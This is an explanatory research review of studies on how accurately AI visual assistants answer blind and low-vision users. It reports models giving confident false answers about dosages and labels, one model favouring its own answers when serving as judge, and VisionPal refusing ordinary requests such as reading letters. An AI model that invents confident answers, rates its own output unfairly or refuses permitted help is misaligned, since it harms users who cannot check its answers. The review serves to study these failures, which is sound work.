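Garg and colleagues started with the 23,431 photos in the VizWiz training set and kept those that contained text and that most of the five crowdworkers who saw each one could describe. Four researchers then picked out the photos of products and dropped any whose product they couldn't identify with confidence. Of the 1,859 photos left, 729 were clean and 1,130 had problems such as blur, bad framing or rotation. The four researchers spent more than three months reviewing and annotating the photos with problems.

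Four models each captioned every photo, producing 7,436 captions. The researchers hid which model had written each caption and shuffled the photos. They all coded the same 200 captions for practice and reached 0.859 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works for more than two coders. They then divided up the rest and discussed only the hard cases, so most captions had a single coder.

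| Model | Clean photos | Photos with any problem | Photos with several problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 75% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 72% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86% | 44% | 36% |
| Molmo 72B | 87% | 36% | 28% |

GPT-4.1 made 295 errors, 284 of them on the poor photos, so its overall accuracy would depend mostly on the share of poor photos. Its accuracy was 84 percent on this set, but it would be much higher for someone who frames labels well and might be lower for someone with a hand tremor.

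The wrong answers were often plausible. One photo showed a 12-pack of Sprite Zero with the name "Sprite" out of the frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models called it Pepsi Zero. In another photo, Gemini identified a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries, Llama identified it as tomato soup, and Molmo identified it as turkey chili. A sighted person could identify both products from the same photos.

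Photos often have more than one problem, so Garg and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how much each problem on its own changed the odds of a correct caption, meaning the number of correct captions for each incorrect one. Across the four models, blur reduced the odds by 88 percent, bad framing by 85 percent and rotation by 80 percent.

An 88 percent drop in the odds of a correct caption is a much smaller drop in accuracy. In the regression for GPT-4.1 alone, a photo with none of the three problems had odds of about 61 to 1, or 98 percent accuracy. Blur cut the odds by 94 percent, to just under 4 to 1, or about 79 percent accuracy. Bad framing cut them by 92 percent. If the two effects multiplied, a photo that was both blurred and badly framed would have only a 24 percent chance of a correct caption. The regression estimate is about 70 percent, because the second problem lowers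 the odds less once the first has hidden much of the label.

The biggest problem was blur for GPT-4.1 and Llama, framing for Gemini, and rotation for Molmo. A user who learns to work around one app's main weakness may therefore have to learn a different workaround for another.

The survey respondents judged fairly well which problems mattered, rating framing and blur as the ones that most affected captions and rotation as the least important of six. They also complained about rounded bottles and cans, but in the audit a rounded label made no significant difference by itself. These findings may not conflict, because one respondent's trouble was with the instructions on eye drop bottles, while the audit tested only whether the model could name the product. Garg and colleagues could not reliably score expiry dates or ingredient lists, which respondents also wanted, because the photos often didn't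 show them.

The researchers left out photos that people could not identify, so the 75 percent figure covers only answerable photos, and the audit didn't test whether the models would abstain on the others. There may be many such photos, since Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packaging in which only 46 percent were legible. They also compared different photos rather than sharp and blurred versions of the same one, so other differences between the photos may account for some of the effect of blur.

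It can also be unclear how a model arrived at a right answer. GPT-4.1 and Gemini identified Tide Pods from a photo that cut the name to "Tid" and "DS". Guessing from part of a logo is useful, but it can give the wrong answer when a rival product has similar packaging. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (Azim, Borg and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem by testing whether open models can find the part of a VizWiz photo that holds the answer.

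### Five tests based on a user survey

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025), the study by Søgaard's group, covered more tasks and used automatic scoring. The researchers refined their questionnaire over two rounds with blind and visually impaired people, then recruited 106 participants online. About 87 percent used AI as a visual assistant or would use it, and inaccuracy was a leading complaint. Participants also mentioned Braille, cultural references and other languages.

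The researchers turned these answers into five tests and ran thirteen freely available models on them. All the models were small, with at most 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the results are weak evidence about the larger commercial models behind apps such as Be My AI.

The models wrote captions for 500 VizWiz photos, plus 324 that contained something specific to a culture. The researchers scored the captions with RefCLIPScore, which uses a separate model, CLIP, to turn images and sentences into lists of numbers so that similar content gets similar lists. A caption scores well if its numbers are close to those of the photo and of a caption written by a person. Scores on the ordinary photos ranged from 71 to 81 out of 100. On the cultural photos, some models scored about the same and others scored at least 20 points lower.

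A high score doesn't guarantee that a caption has the detail a user needs. The researchers read 100 cultural captions from each of the two best models and found that about a third were accurate but generic. For example, a caption might describe a bird on a coin but not include that it is a red-crowned crane on a South Korean 500-won coin.

Researchers translated 500 VizWiz questions into 34 languages. Each question has ten answers from sighted people. Under the usual scoring rule, a model gets full marks if its answer matches at least three of them and part marks if it matches one or two. When asked for the title of a book, nine people wrote "dog years" and one wrote "dog years: memoir". The answer "dog years" would get full marks, and "dog years: memoir" would get about a third. "The book is called Dog Years" would get nothing, because the wording has to match.

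PaliGemma scored highest in English, at 76 percent, but its training data included VizWiz questions. It scored 17 percent in the other languages. Models often answered non-English questions in English, which this method counts as wrong even if the answer is true. Qwen2-VL had the best multilingual result, at 45 percent.

Researchers tested eight AI models on transcribing images of English sentences in Braille. They scored the transcriptions with chrF++, which measures how many short runs of letters and words a transcription shares with the original. This measure suits transcription because there is only one correct text. Qwen2-VL scored 74 out of 100, and the other seven models scored 10 or less.

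In a set of videos from blind and low-vision people, AI models recognised everyday objects more often than assistive ones. One model called a liquid level indicator, which beeps when a cup is nearly full, a measuring cup.

Some questions about the videos asked for a description or a location, and others couldn't be answered from the video. One of these was about the text on a parcel, and the model answered "Amazon" when it should have said that the video didn't show enough to tell. The researchers used another model to compare each video answer with a reference answer and score it from one to three.

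### Why automatic scores can mislead

Older automatic scores count the words that a caption shares with a reference caption. If the reference is "a can of Great Value light red kidney beans", a caption that says "dark" instead of "light" contains eight of its nine words, while the correct caption "Great Value light red kidney beans" contains only six. A score based on the share of reference words would rank the wrong caption higher.

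Garg and colleagues rejected scores that compare a caption with a reference, because a caption with a serious error can still look close to the reference. They also rejected scores that use the photo itself, since a blurry photo may distort the score as well as the caption. Closeness to a reference does not measure what blind and low-vision users prefer.

An AI model used as a judge can recognise that "soft drink" and "soda" mean the same thing, and it costs far less than months of human coding. But it may share the weaknesses of the models it judges. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges by inserting twelve kinds of error, including omitted evidence and unsafe advice, into good answers to questions about video. Two members of the team checked 200 of the altered answers and found the intended error in 95 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.849.

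GPT-5.4, the best judge, named the kind of error correctly 53 percent of the time when given two guesses per answer. Random guessing would have scored about 17 percent. In an easier test, the judges only had to choose between a good answer and a spoiled copy. Zhao and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and GPT-5.4 chose the good answer both times in 65 percent of pairs.

When GPT-5.4 judged its own answer against the reference answer, it chose its own in 94 percent of pairs. Some of its answers may have been better than the reference, but GPT-5.4 still looks like a poor judge for an audit that compares it with a rival. Some of the smaller judges had a different bias. One chose the longer of two equivalent answers 80 percent of the time, which would favour the long-winded descriptions that users complain about.

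Model judges were about five points more accurate on average when they had tools to detect objects and measure depth and checked for one group of errors at a time. An auditor who wants to use a model as judge can have people code a sample of the same answers, then calculate kappa to measure how well the people and the judge agree. The sample has to include enough wrong answers to show whether the judge catches them.

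### Tests on 2026 models

Newer models have replaced all the ones tested by Garg and colleagues and by Karamolegkou and colleagues, so neither set of accuracy figures describes a tool that someone might download today. Garg and colleagues published their dataset, so others could run the same 1,859 photos through current models. They would have to code the new captions by hand and check that the photos were not in the models' training data.

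*Learning to Read Braille* (Jangra, Gawane and colleagues, 2026) tests AI transcription on 259 real images of Braille from websites and books. Two people transcribed each image. Of the images, 215 were in Grade 1, which spells words out letter by letter, and 44 were in Grade 2, which uses contractions and is the form in most books and signs. An AI transcription counted as correct only if every character was right.

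| System | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with image tools | 88% | 41% |
| Small model trained on artificial Braille images | 87% | 61% |

GPT-6.1 Sol did about five times as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on Grade 1 braille. Claude Opus 5.5 did even better because it could crop and enlarge the image, but it took about three minutes and cost more than 50 cents per image. The Grade 2 texts were about six times as long, so some of the drop in performance from Grade 1 may be due to length rather than contractions. Jangra and colleagues also found that models often produced fluent but wrong transcriptions instead of abstaining.

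The small model succeeded partly because the researchers made its training images look like real photographs, with uneven light, paper texture and odd angles. Another copy, which they trained on artificial images that Karamolegkou and colleagues had made, perfectly transcribed 96 percent of new images of the same kind but only 3 percent of the real Grade 1 photos.

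## Do ratings match accuracy when the same uses are both rated and checked?

Comparing ratings with accuracy requires the photo, the app's output and the user's rating from the same use. A group at Cornell University collected all three in two diary studies. In each, blind and low-vision people used an app for two weeks in their daily lives and rated it after each use, and the researchers later checked the output against the photos. In the 2024 study, which used a weak captioning model, ratings were low overall but higher when the output was more accurate. In the study of VisionPal, which ran on GPT-4o, ratings were high although 22 percent of the answers to users' questions contained false information. The VisionPal researchers did not publish how users rated those answers.

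### The 2024 study

In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues gave 16 American adults an app that imitated Seeing AI's scene description mode. Twelve identified as blind and four as having low vision, and all already used Seeing AI. The app sent each photo to Microsoft's captioning service and returned one description. It could not read text, and users could not ask follow-up questions.

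After each description, users rated their satisfaction from one to five and their trust from one to four. The researchers meant the trust scale to capture willingness to act on the description, so "not at all" meant that the user would not. Two researchers also scored accuracy, giving a description one if it did not match what a sighted person would see in the photo, two if it partly matched and three if it mostly matched. They analysed 316 entries.

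| Measure | Average | Entries with the lowest score | Entries with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.76 | 91 | 58 |
| Trust (1 to 4) | 2.43 | 101 | 76 |
| Accuracy (1 to 3) | 1.96 | 114 | 101 |

We can't tell from these averages alone whether users rated the bad descriptions lower, because the low ratings might have gone to the good ones. The researchers compared ratings and accuracy entry by entry, using a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that allows for some people rating more generously than others. More accurate descriptions got higher satisfaction and trust scores, with t-statistics of 9.4 and 11.4 respectively. A t-statistic of about 2 is usually enough for statistical significance.

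Users could often judge a description because they already knew what was in the photo. One man photographed his kitchen sink and was disappointed that the app missed the dishes and silverware. A woman took many of her photos in the neighbourhood where she had lived for six years, and checked others with her remaining sight or by asking her spouse. In 38 entries, people used the app on something familiar just to test it. Gonzalez and colleagues suspect that some did so only because the study required a photo a day, so the match between ratings and accuracy may have been closer than in ordinary use.

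People who were testing or learning the app also gave higher satisfaction scores than people with any other goal, after controlling for accuracy. An inaccurate description can still be useful to someone who wants to know whether the app recognises a telephone from across the room.

Some inaccurate descriptions got high ratings because users could still work out what they needed from them. A 24-year-old woman with low vision wanted to know what was on a church pew, and the app described a wood cabinet with a white device on it. She worked out that the cabinet was the pew's shelf and the device was a sheet of paper, probably the sermon notes. She gave the description four out of five for satisfaction and three out of four for trust.

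Another woman photographed a chapel to find out whether she would be alone there. The description didn't mention any people, so she concluded the chapel was empty. She was right, but the description might have been the same if the app had missed someone in the back row.

### How the VisionPal study worked

Between October and December 2024, the Cornell group ran a similar study with VisionPal and 20 new participants, 13 of them blind and 7 with low vision. Each had an introductory session of about an hour, used the app for two weeks with a daily reminder, and then discussed their entries in an interview of 60 to 90 minutes.

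Unlike the 2024 app, VisionPal let users chat about the picture after hearing the description. The researchers limited the opening description to one sentence to see what people would ask. They gave GPT-4o no other rules, including any about when to decline.

A six-question survey followed each use. Users rated their satisfaction and trust from one to five, then wrote where they were, what they had wanted to know, what problems they had and anything else they wanted to add. They used the app 551 times and rated 446 of those uses.

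To check the output, three researchers coded two participants' diaries together to agree on the rules, then divided up the rest. Afterward, one of them reviewed all the codes and confirmed the changes with the others. Neither Cornell study reports an agreement figure such as kappa.

Opening descriptions scored three if they contained no hallucinations, two if they contained one, and one if they contained more. For follow-up questions, the researchers first decided which could be answered from the photo. For example, a photo of a cat can show whether it is asleep, but not what it is feeling. Of the 626 questions users asked, 549 were answerable, and the researchers sorted VisionPal's replies to those into seven categories.

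| Category | What it covers | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A full answer with no errors | 311 (56.6%) |
| Partially correct | Nothing false, but something missing, such as one colour of a shirt | 35 (6.4%) |
| Partially incorrect | True and false information together, such as cooking instructions with the wrong time | 43 (7.8%) |
| Incorrect | Only false information | 79 (14.4%) |
| Abstained | A statement that the app could not give the information | 59 (10.8%) |
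| Ignored | Unrelated information | 4 (0.7%) |
| No response | A technical failure | 18 (3.3%) |

The two categories with false information add up to 122 replies, or 22.2 percent. Excluding abstentions, ignored questions and technical failures, 26 percent of the remaining 468 answers contained something false.

The true number of false answers was probably higher, because the table leaves out the 77 unanswerable questions. The researchers observed that when text was unreadable, VisionPal gave a confident-sounding answer instead of abstaining.

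### Good descriptions, unreliable answers

VisionPal's opening descriptions were much better than its answers. The researchers found no hallucination in 505 of 550 descriptions (91.8 percent), and the average score was 2.91 out of 3.

That average can't be compared directly with the much lower 1.96 in the 2024 study, because the two scales measure different things. The 2024 scale measured how well a description matched the scene, while the VisionPal scale counted only false statements. A vague description such as "a can on a counter" would get full marks on the VisionPal scale without telling the user what was in the can. GPT-4o was very likely the better describer, but the gap between the averages doesn't show by how much.

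VisionPal did worst on questions that required reading text, which were also the most common kind. Of 156 text questions, it answered 64 correctly or partly correctly, gave false information on 54 (34.6 percent) and abstained on 28. Text questions made up 28 percent of the answerable questions but accounted for 44 percent of the answers with false information. VisionPal did better when people asked it to identify an object (57.9 percent correct), confirm something they suspected (68.3 percent) or describe a feature such as colour (77.1 percent). About 32 percent of its answers about the location of things had errors, though people asked only 21 such questions.

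One likely reason for the gap is that the model can leave details out of a description that a user may later ask about. A one-sentence description of a cereal box can omit the sugar content, but a user who asks for the grams of sugar per serving needs a number. The researchers also attribute the gap to training on human feedback, which may reward plausible answers over precise ones and discourage models from expressing uncertainty, but their study did not test that explanation.

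Users asked at least one question in 68 percent of entries. One participant, a Paralympic athlete, complained that getting all the information felt "like pulling teeth". *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to make the opening description more useful by showing the model questions that blind people had asked about similar photos. The system anticipated what the user wanted in 15.2 percent of cases, so most users would still have to ask.

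### Did users trust the wrong answers?

VisionPal's users were mostly happy with it, rating their satisfaction 4.13 out of 5 on average. Of the 446 rated entries, 227 got the top score and only 31 got a one or a two. Average trust was 3.76, between "somewhat trustworthy" and "trustworthy", and only 26 entries got a low trust score.

Users rated whole entries, which could include as many as seven questions or none, so comparing those 26 entries with the 122 answers that contained false information doesn't show that users missed most of the errors. In 176 entries, the user heard the opening description and asked no questions. A high rating for one of those entries would usually be fair, since more than 90 percent of the opening descriptions contained no false statements.

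Users gave trust scores to whole entries, which could contain more than one answer, so comparing the scores with the number of false answers takes a rough calculation. Users averaged about 1.7 questions per conversation. If each entry with false answers contained two, there would be 61 such entries. If people rated these as often as other entries, about 49 would have ratings, nearly twice the number of low trust scores. If each contained only one, about 99 would have ratings. Some users therefore probably gave middling or high trust scores to entries that contained false answers.

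The published average and the shares of high and low scores imply that about a third of the rated entries got a three, "somewhat trustworthy". If most of the false answers were in that third, users had some doubt about most of the answers that were wrong. If the false answers were spread evenly over all the scores, the trust ratings were unrelated to accuracy. The published figures are consistent with either case, because the researchers broke the ratings down by the user's goal and location but not by whether the answer was right.

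Grouping entries by goal gives a coarser comparison, in which ratings seem to have followed accuracy to some extent. Questions about reading text got more false answers than any other kind, and entries with that goal also got low ratings more often than the others. People were dissatisfied with 20 percent of the entries about finding an object, and VisionPal often got positions wrong.

*Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary analysis of 60 VisionPal entries from six of the participants. The average ratings, 4.15 for satisfaction and 3.75 for trust, were almost the same as in the full study, but 72.5 percent of the answers were correct, compared with 56.6 percent in the full study.

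Some of that difference may come from the coding, because the preliminary analysis did not set aside unanswerable questions and may have counted a justified abstention as correct. One man also asked 33 of the 80 questions. Even so, the six people in the sample seem to have received better answers than the whole group without giving higher ratings. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues warned that developers who measure and optimise only satisfaction and trust could mislead or harm users.

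The participants were rating an app for the people who built it, so they may have scored it higher out of politeness. That is unlikely to explain the whole score, because the same group also built the 2024 app, which its users rated 2.76 on the same five-point satisfaction scale.

### How users found out

The low ratings that the researchers describe mostly came from people who had another way to learn the answer. One man discovered in the confusion of boarding that the app had given him the wrong airplane seat number, and he rated his satisfaction one out of five. Another man asked VisionPal whether his cheese had blue mould. It said there was none, but a friend nearby saw the mould, and the man gave the app a low trust score. If he had been alone, he might have eaten the cheese and rated the answer as trustworthy.

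Touch can expose some errors too. When a man asked how to change his printer's ink cartridge, VisionPal's instructions mentioned braille markings that did not exist, and he challenged the instructions.

Misread numbers on a label are harder to catch. VisionPal frequently made mistakes with cooking instructions and medicine dosages, such as giving wrong temperatures, times or portion quantities. A blind person alone at home can't detect these errors by touch, so they may have no reason to rate the answer lower. In the preliminary analysis, a 72-year-old woman with no light perception asked how much Tylenol she should take. The researchers did not publish the reply or her rating of it.

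Experience with an app can also mislead people about uses they have not checked. One 25-year-old woman gradually stopped cross-checking VisionPal's answers because it had been right so often. If she had based that trust on its descriptions, it would be a poor guide to how accurately the app reads recipes.

### Refusals

VisionPal abstained on 59 answerable questions, including 28 about text and 15 about identifying people or objects. It refused to read text mostly because the model treated the content as sensitive. The researchers counted medical, financial or other sensitive content in 91 of the 551 entries.

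VisionPal was inconsistent about people's appearance as well as about their letters. It refused several times when one woman asked about gender or eye colour, but it described two other participants' own appearance to them. A man who mistyped his request as "Discord a man there" accidentally got past the content rule. The researchers concluded that the content, the wording of the request and the composition of the photo all influenced whether the model refused.

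If a tool refuses to read a letter, a blind person may have to ask a sighted relative or neighbour to read it, so a rule meant to protect privacy can leave the user with less of it. The woman who could not get an answer about eye colour told the researchers she would have preferred a best guess with a caveat.

Refusals probably affect ratings more than false answers do, because users always know when the app has refused. The researchers attributed the lower ratings for reading text to unpredictable refusals and to the app sometimes summarising a label instead of reading it in full. They did not measure the effect of false answers separately, so users may have marked VisionPal down for the letters it would not read but not for the labels it misread. If so, training the app to please its users might teach it to guess more often.

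### Who used VisionPal, and for what

Everyone in the study had already used Seeing AI or Be My AI, and many had used several such apps. Experienced users may frame photos better and ask clearer questions than beginners, so VisionPal may be less accurate for beginners than it was in the study. Experienced users may also be quicker to doubt a strange answer, so the average trust score might not apply to beginners.

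The researchers also told participants not to make critical decisions based only on the app's answers. That was a reasonable precaution, but the study therefore can't show how much people would rely on VisionPal without the warning. The warning may also have lowered the trust ratings or kept people from using the app for their most serious questions.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), two months before the researchers presented the VisionPal results at a conference. Developers could still use the model in their own apps at the time.

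One participant completed 4 entries and another 45, and the four most active people supplied about 35 percent of the rated entries. The researchers adjusted for this uneven use when they calculated how common each goal and location was, but the averages for ratings and accuracy count every entry or question equally. The most active participant, a potter, asked a tenth of all the questions. He often photographed his own clay pieces and asked whether they looked realistic or functional. VisionPal's accuracy would probably have been lower if he had used it to read his mail instead.

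## Can blind users tell when the AI is wrong?

Researchers can test whether people notice an AI tool's errors by giving them answers already known to be right or wrong and recording which ones they accept. Ratings and audits don't measure this. A user who rates a wrong answer four out of five may have missed the error, or may have noticed it and not minded.

### Hits and false alarms

The test has to include right answers as well as wrong ones. Otherwise a participant who doubted everything would get a perfect score. Each response then falls into one of four groups:

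| | Participant doubts the answer | Participant accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The answer is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Researchers calculate two rates from these counts:

hit rate = hits / all wrong answers

false-alarm rate = false alarms / all right answers

Suppose an app reads 100 labels aloud to a blind woman and gets 20 wrong. She doubts 10 of the wrong readings (a 50 percent hit rate) and 4 of the 80 right ones (a 5 percent false-alarm rate). The app's maker then adds a warning about mistakes. In a second test with the same mix of right and wrong readings, she doubts 14 of the wrong ones (70 percent) and 28 of the right ones (35 percent). The gap between her hit rate and false-alarm rate has shrunk from 45 points to 35. The warning lowered her trust without making her better at telling which readings were wrong, and she now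 needs another way to read 28 labels that the app read correctly.

Researchers already use this design with the general public. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment in which a chatbot helped people with a difficult quiz and mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones. The experimenters separately scored how well participants told the two apart and how inclined they were to accept answers in general.

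### Explaining away a wrong caption

In an early study, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017, *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*) sat with six blind Twitter users as they went through 14 tweets with pictures and automatic captions. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned the participants that some captions would be wrong, and many captions opened with a phrase such as "I'm not really confident".

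The participants believed many of the wrong captions. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton disputed the idea that the country's best days were over. The caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night, but the photo showed Clinton walking onto a stage. A 56-year-old woman reconciled the caption with the tweet by imagining an older man on the skateboard. She had told the researchers that she only half trusted the captions and normally had her daughter check a photo before she retweeted it, but she then said she would probably have retweeted this one. An interviewer who asked only about her habits would have concluded that she was careful.

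MacLeod and colleagues then tested caption wording online with 100 blind and visually impaired people, who each read ten tweets. One group saw captions that stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and the other saw captions that stressed the chance of error ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). Overall trust was about the same in both groups, averaging 3.9 out of 5. The wording about error lowered trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale when the caption clashed with the tweet, but the wording made no difference when the caption fitted.

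The researchers sorted the captions by whether they fitted the tweet, not by whether they were right, so that result does not necessarily show better detection of errors. All four captions that clashed with their tweets were at least partly wrong, but so were some that fitted. For example, a caption under a tweet about wildlife photos described a bear swimming, but the picture showed two otters. Another, under a grocery chain's tweet about summer food, described broccoli, but the picture showed pasta with pesto. People who saw the wording about error found the fitting captions slightly more helpful than other participants did. The wording may help users doubt captions that already sound odd, but it would not help with a plausible mistake such as a wrong dosage.

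### The Maryland experiment

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured error detection more directly. They sent 12 blind and low-vision people 15 packaged foods and drinks each to use at home, along with a phone running an object recogniser built for the study. Participants were told which items were in the set. They then picked up an item at random, photographed it, heard the app's label, and said whether the label was right and how sure they were. When the app answered "Don't know", they took another photo. Each person went through the set twice, for 30 trials.

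The app was right 76 percent of the time. These are the averages per person (they add up to slightly less than 30):

| | Participant accepted the label | Participant doubted the label |
|---|---|---|
| The label was right | 21.83 | 0.83 |
| The label was wrong | 3.67 | 3.17 |

(Hong and Kacorri call a right label that the participant accepted a "true positive", so their "false positive" is a wrong label that the participant believed.)

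Participants caught an average of 49 percent of the wrong labels, but this varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 32 points. They doubted only about 4 percent of the correct labels, a figure calculated from the averages in the table. Participants seldom doubted the app, and when they did, they were right about four times out of five. Their checking reduced the share of wrong labels from 24 percent of those they heard to about 14 percent of those they accepted.

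Participants were certain or very certain about 84 percent of the wrong labels they accepted, compared with 90 percent of the right ones, so asking how sure they were would have done little to reveal errors. After the task, eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

In interviews before the experiment, participants also described the commercial apps they used regularly, giving 20 pairs of a person and an app. They reported never encountering an error in six of these pairs and never checking the output in nine. Hong and Kacorri point out that people may not have noticed every error. One participant said of using Seeing AI on banknotes, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it".

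The participants caught errors mainly when the label didn't match what they could feel or when they could compare the labels of two items. One man could tell diced tomatoes from chicken broth because the broth is more liquid. One woman noticed a mistake only when the app labeled two similar cans of sparkling water as apricot, although one was mango. With only one can, she would have had nothing to compare. People also can't tell Coca-Cola from Diet Coke by touch, because the cans feel the same.

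Practice did not help much. The hit rate was 51 percent in the first round and 46 percent in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The average time to decide fell from 6.75 seconds to 4.22. Two rounds in one session are too few to show the effect of months of use.

Some features of the experiment probably made errors easier to catch than in daily life. The participants knew they were looking for errors, and they knew all 15 possible answers. The recogniser also gave a short label, not a paragraph like a multimodal model, and Hong and Kacorri expected longer descriptions to make errors harder to detect. However, people at home usually know what they have bought, which can help them notice a wrong answer.

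### How many wrong answers go unnoticed?

The following illustration combines two different studies, so it is not a measurement of any app. VisionPal gave false information in 22 percent of its answers to answerable questions, and the Maryland participants missed about half of the errors they met. If both figures applied to the same user, then out of 100 answers:

100 × 0.22 × 0.5 = 11 wrong and unnoticed

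This covers only the first two links in the chain from a wrong answer to harm.

The 11 answers are also a larger share of the answers the user believes than of all 100. About 63 of the 100 would be correct or partly correct, and with a false-alarm rate of 4 percent, the user would believe about 60 of them. She would therefore believe roughly 71 answers in total, and 11 of those, or about 15 percent, would contain something false.

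If she noticed 70 percent of the errors, she would miss about 7 wrong answers. If she noticed 30 percent, she would miss about 15. Her rate may be low for text. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of how blind users control conversations about images, participants checked text readings less often than descriptions or the locations of objects. VisionPal also gave more false answers about text than about anything else.

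### How people check for themselves

In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people about how they verify what apps tell them. All of them used visual assistance daily or weekly, and 25 were totally blind or had only light perception. Before the interview, the researchers asked each person for three answers from their own use: one they were confident about, one they were unsure about and one they doubted. They could then discuss particular answers instead of general habits.

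Many participants learned an app's limits by trying it on things they already knew. One took Be My AI to a familiar bar, where it listed brands the participant knew the bar didn't sell. Others had learned to correct predictable errors, such as a text reader reading ".com" as "dot corn". Several advised beginners to experiment where a mistake would do no harm.

They also used touch and hearing. One participant could tell beans from corn by shaking the can. Another was told that a package was possibly an ice pop but recognised three ears of corn through the cellophane. Hong and Kacorri also mention smell, and note that neither touch nor smell is practical for distant objects or scenes.

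Participants planned to ask a trusted sighted friend or relative to check answers when the stakes were high, and asked whoever was around when the stakes were low. One occasionally asked the driver of a transport service for disabled people to confirm the colour of a shirt. Another checked the app's readings with a partner and learned that it struggled with colourful packaging, which would help in judging later answers too.

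Comparing apps is the check that requires the least help from other people, but it didn't always show whether the AI was right. One participant photographed a room with two apps. One app described a clock and the other a hat, and the participant could not tell whether either was there. A teacher was better able to check a phone extension that Be My AI had read out, by dialling it and reaching the school counsellor.

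Like diaries and surveys, these accounts leave out errors that nobody noticed, so they can't show what share of errors users catch. The checking methods they describe also work badly when a wrong answer is plausible. For example, the app Seeing AI read the date 10/01 on one participant's work document as 1 October instead of 10 January. Both are real dates, and a second app might have made the same mistake.

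Knowledge of the subject and remaining sight both help users notice AI errors. An interviewee in *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught a mistake in a measurement task through previous knowledge, not because the system had signalled any doubt. In *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), a study of an app that highlights objects outdoors for people with low vision, every participant noticed recognition errors by comparing the highlights with what they could see, though they may have missed others.

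Users who notice a bad answer may still blame the wrong cause. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often blamed small errors on their own camera angle or lighting. They may sometimes have been right, since poor photos cause many errors. But someone who always blames the photo will keep trusting the model more than they should.

Even when blind users can check an AI's answer, checking takes time. Participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* who followed AI instructions for fixing computer problems had to carry out each step, wait for the screen reader, and sometimes undo the step to be sure. This could take them minutes, compared with seconds for a sighted person.

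### Showing several answers

If conflicting answers expose errors, an app could collect the conflicts for the user. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested this with 15 blind people, nine of them totally blind and six with light perception. They ran three multimodal large language models (MLLMs) three times each on nine difficult images, producing nine descriptions per image. Each participant read one description for some images, a list of all nine for others, and two combined versions for the rest. One version merged the nine into a single text with the alternatives marked, and the other summarised where the models agreed and disagreed.

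Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims, meaning claims that were false, impossible to confirm from the image, or matters of opinion. Each format got 45 viewings. The counts below leave out opinions and irrelevant remarks:

| | One description | List of nine | Combined versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
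| Share of flags that were correct | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Chen and colleagues report that the combined versions increased the number of claims people flagged as unreliable by 4.9 times. That figure includes false alarms, which rose by 2.6 times. Correct flags rose about fivefold.

The numbers are counts, so they don't show what fraction of the errors participants caught. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and therefore more errors, so a participant who caught the same fraction in each format would still flag more errors in the longer ones. But if people had just become more suspicious and flagged claims at random, the share of correct flags would probably have fallen, and it didn't. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that disagreement among models helps people spot doubtful claims.

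This study is weaker evidence on whether users' trust matches the models' accuracy. The researchers chose images that were likely to make the models disagree, so lower trust was appropriate. They didn't test whether users would still trust good descriptions of easy images, where small differences in wording could raise needless doubts. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

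People who read a single description often relied on poor clues. More than half of their flags were complaints about a lack of detail, and others concerned hesitant phrases. One woman judged a chart description very reliable because it sounded factual, although it contained some of the worst factual errors in the study. When people had several descriptions, inconsistencies between them prompted about 95 percent of the flags.

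Comparing models' answers doesn't expose an error when the models make the same mistake. Three of the four models that Garg and colleagues tested mistook Sprite Zero for Pepsi Zero, so an app that used only those three would report complete agreement.

Seo, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *MAIDR Meets AI*, used the same idea for charts. They took a system that presents data through sound, braille and text and added a chat that gives several AI answers side by side. Eight blind and low-vision people used it to interpret box plots, which show the median and spread of a set of numbers. They compared the AI answers with each other and with the sound, which came from the data and not from the model, so it could expose an error that all the answers shared. Participants who knew more about statistics were better at detecting errors. Some found the side-by-side answers tiring to follow. The study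 did not report a detection rate, so it doesn't show how much these answers improved detection.

Touch can provide a similar check. In *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026), 14 blind and low-vision people explored a map with a finger on a laptop trackpad while asking an AI agent about the places they found. When the agent said that one place was north of another, they could check by moving a finger. An earlier system, ImageExplorer, let blind people explore the layers of an image by touch. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) reports that this made them more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did. Neither result includes a false-alarm rate.

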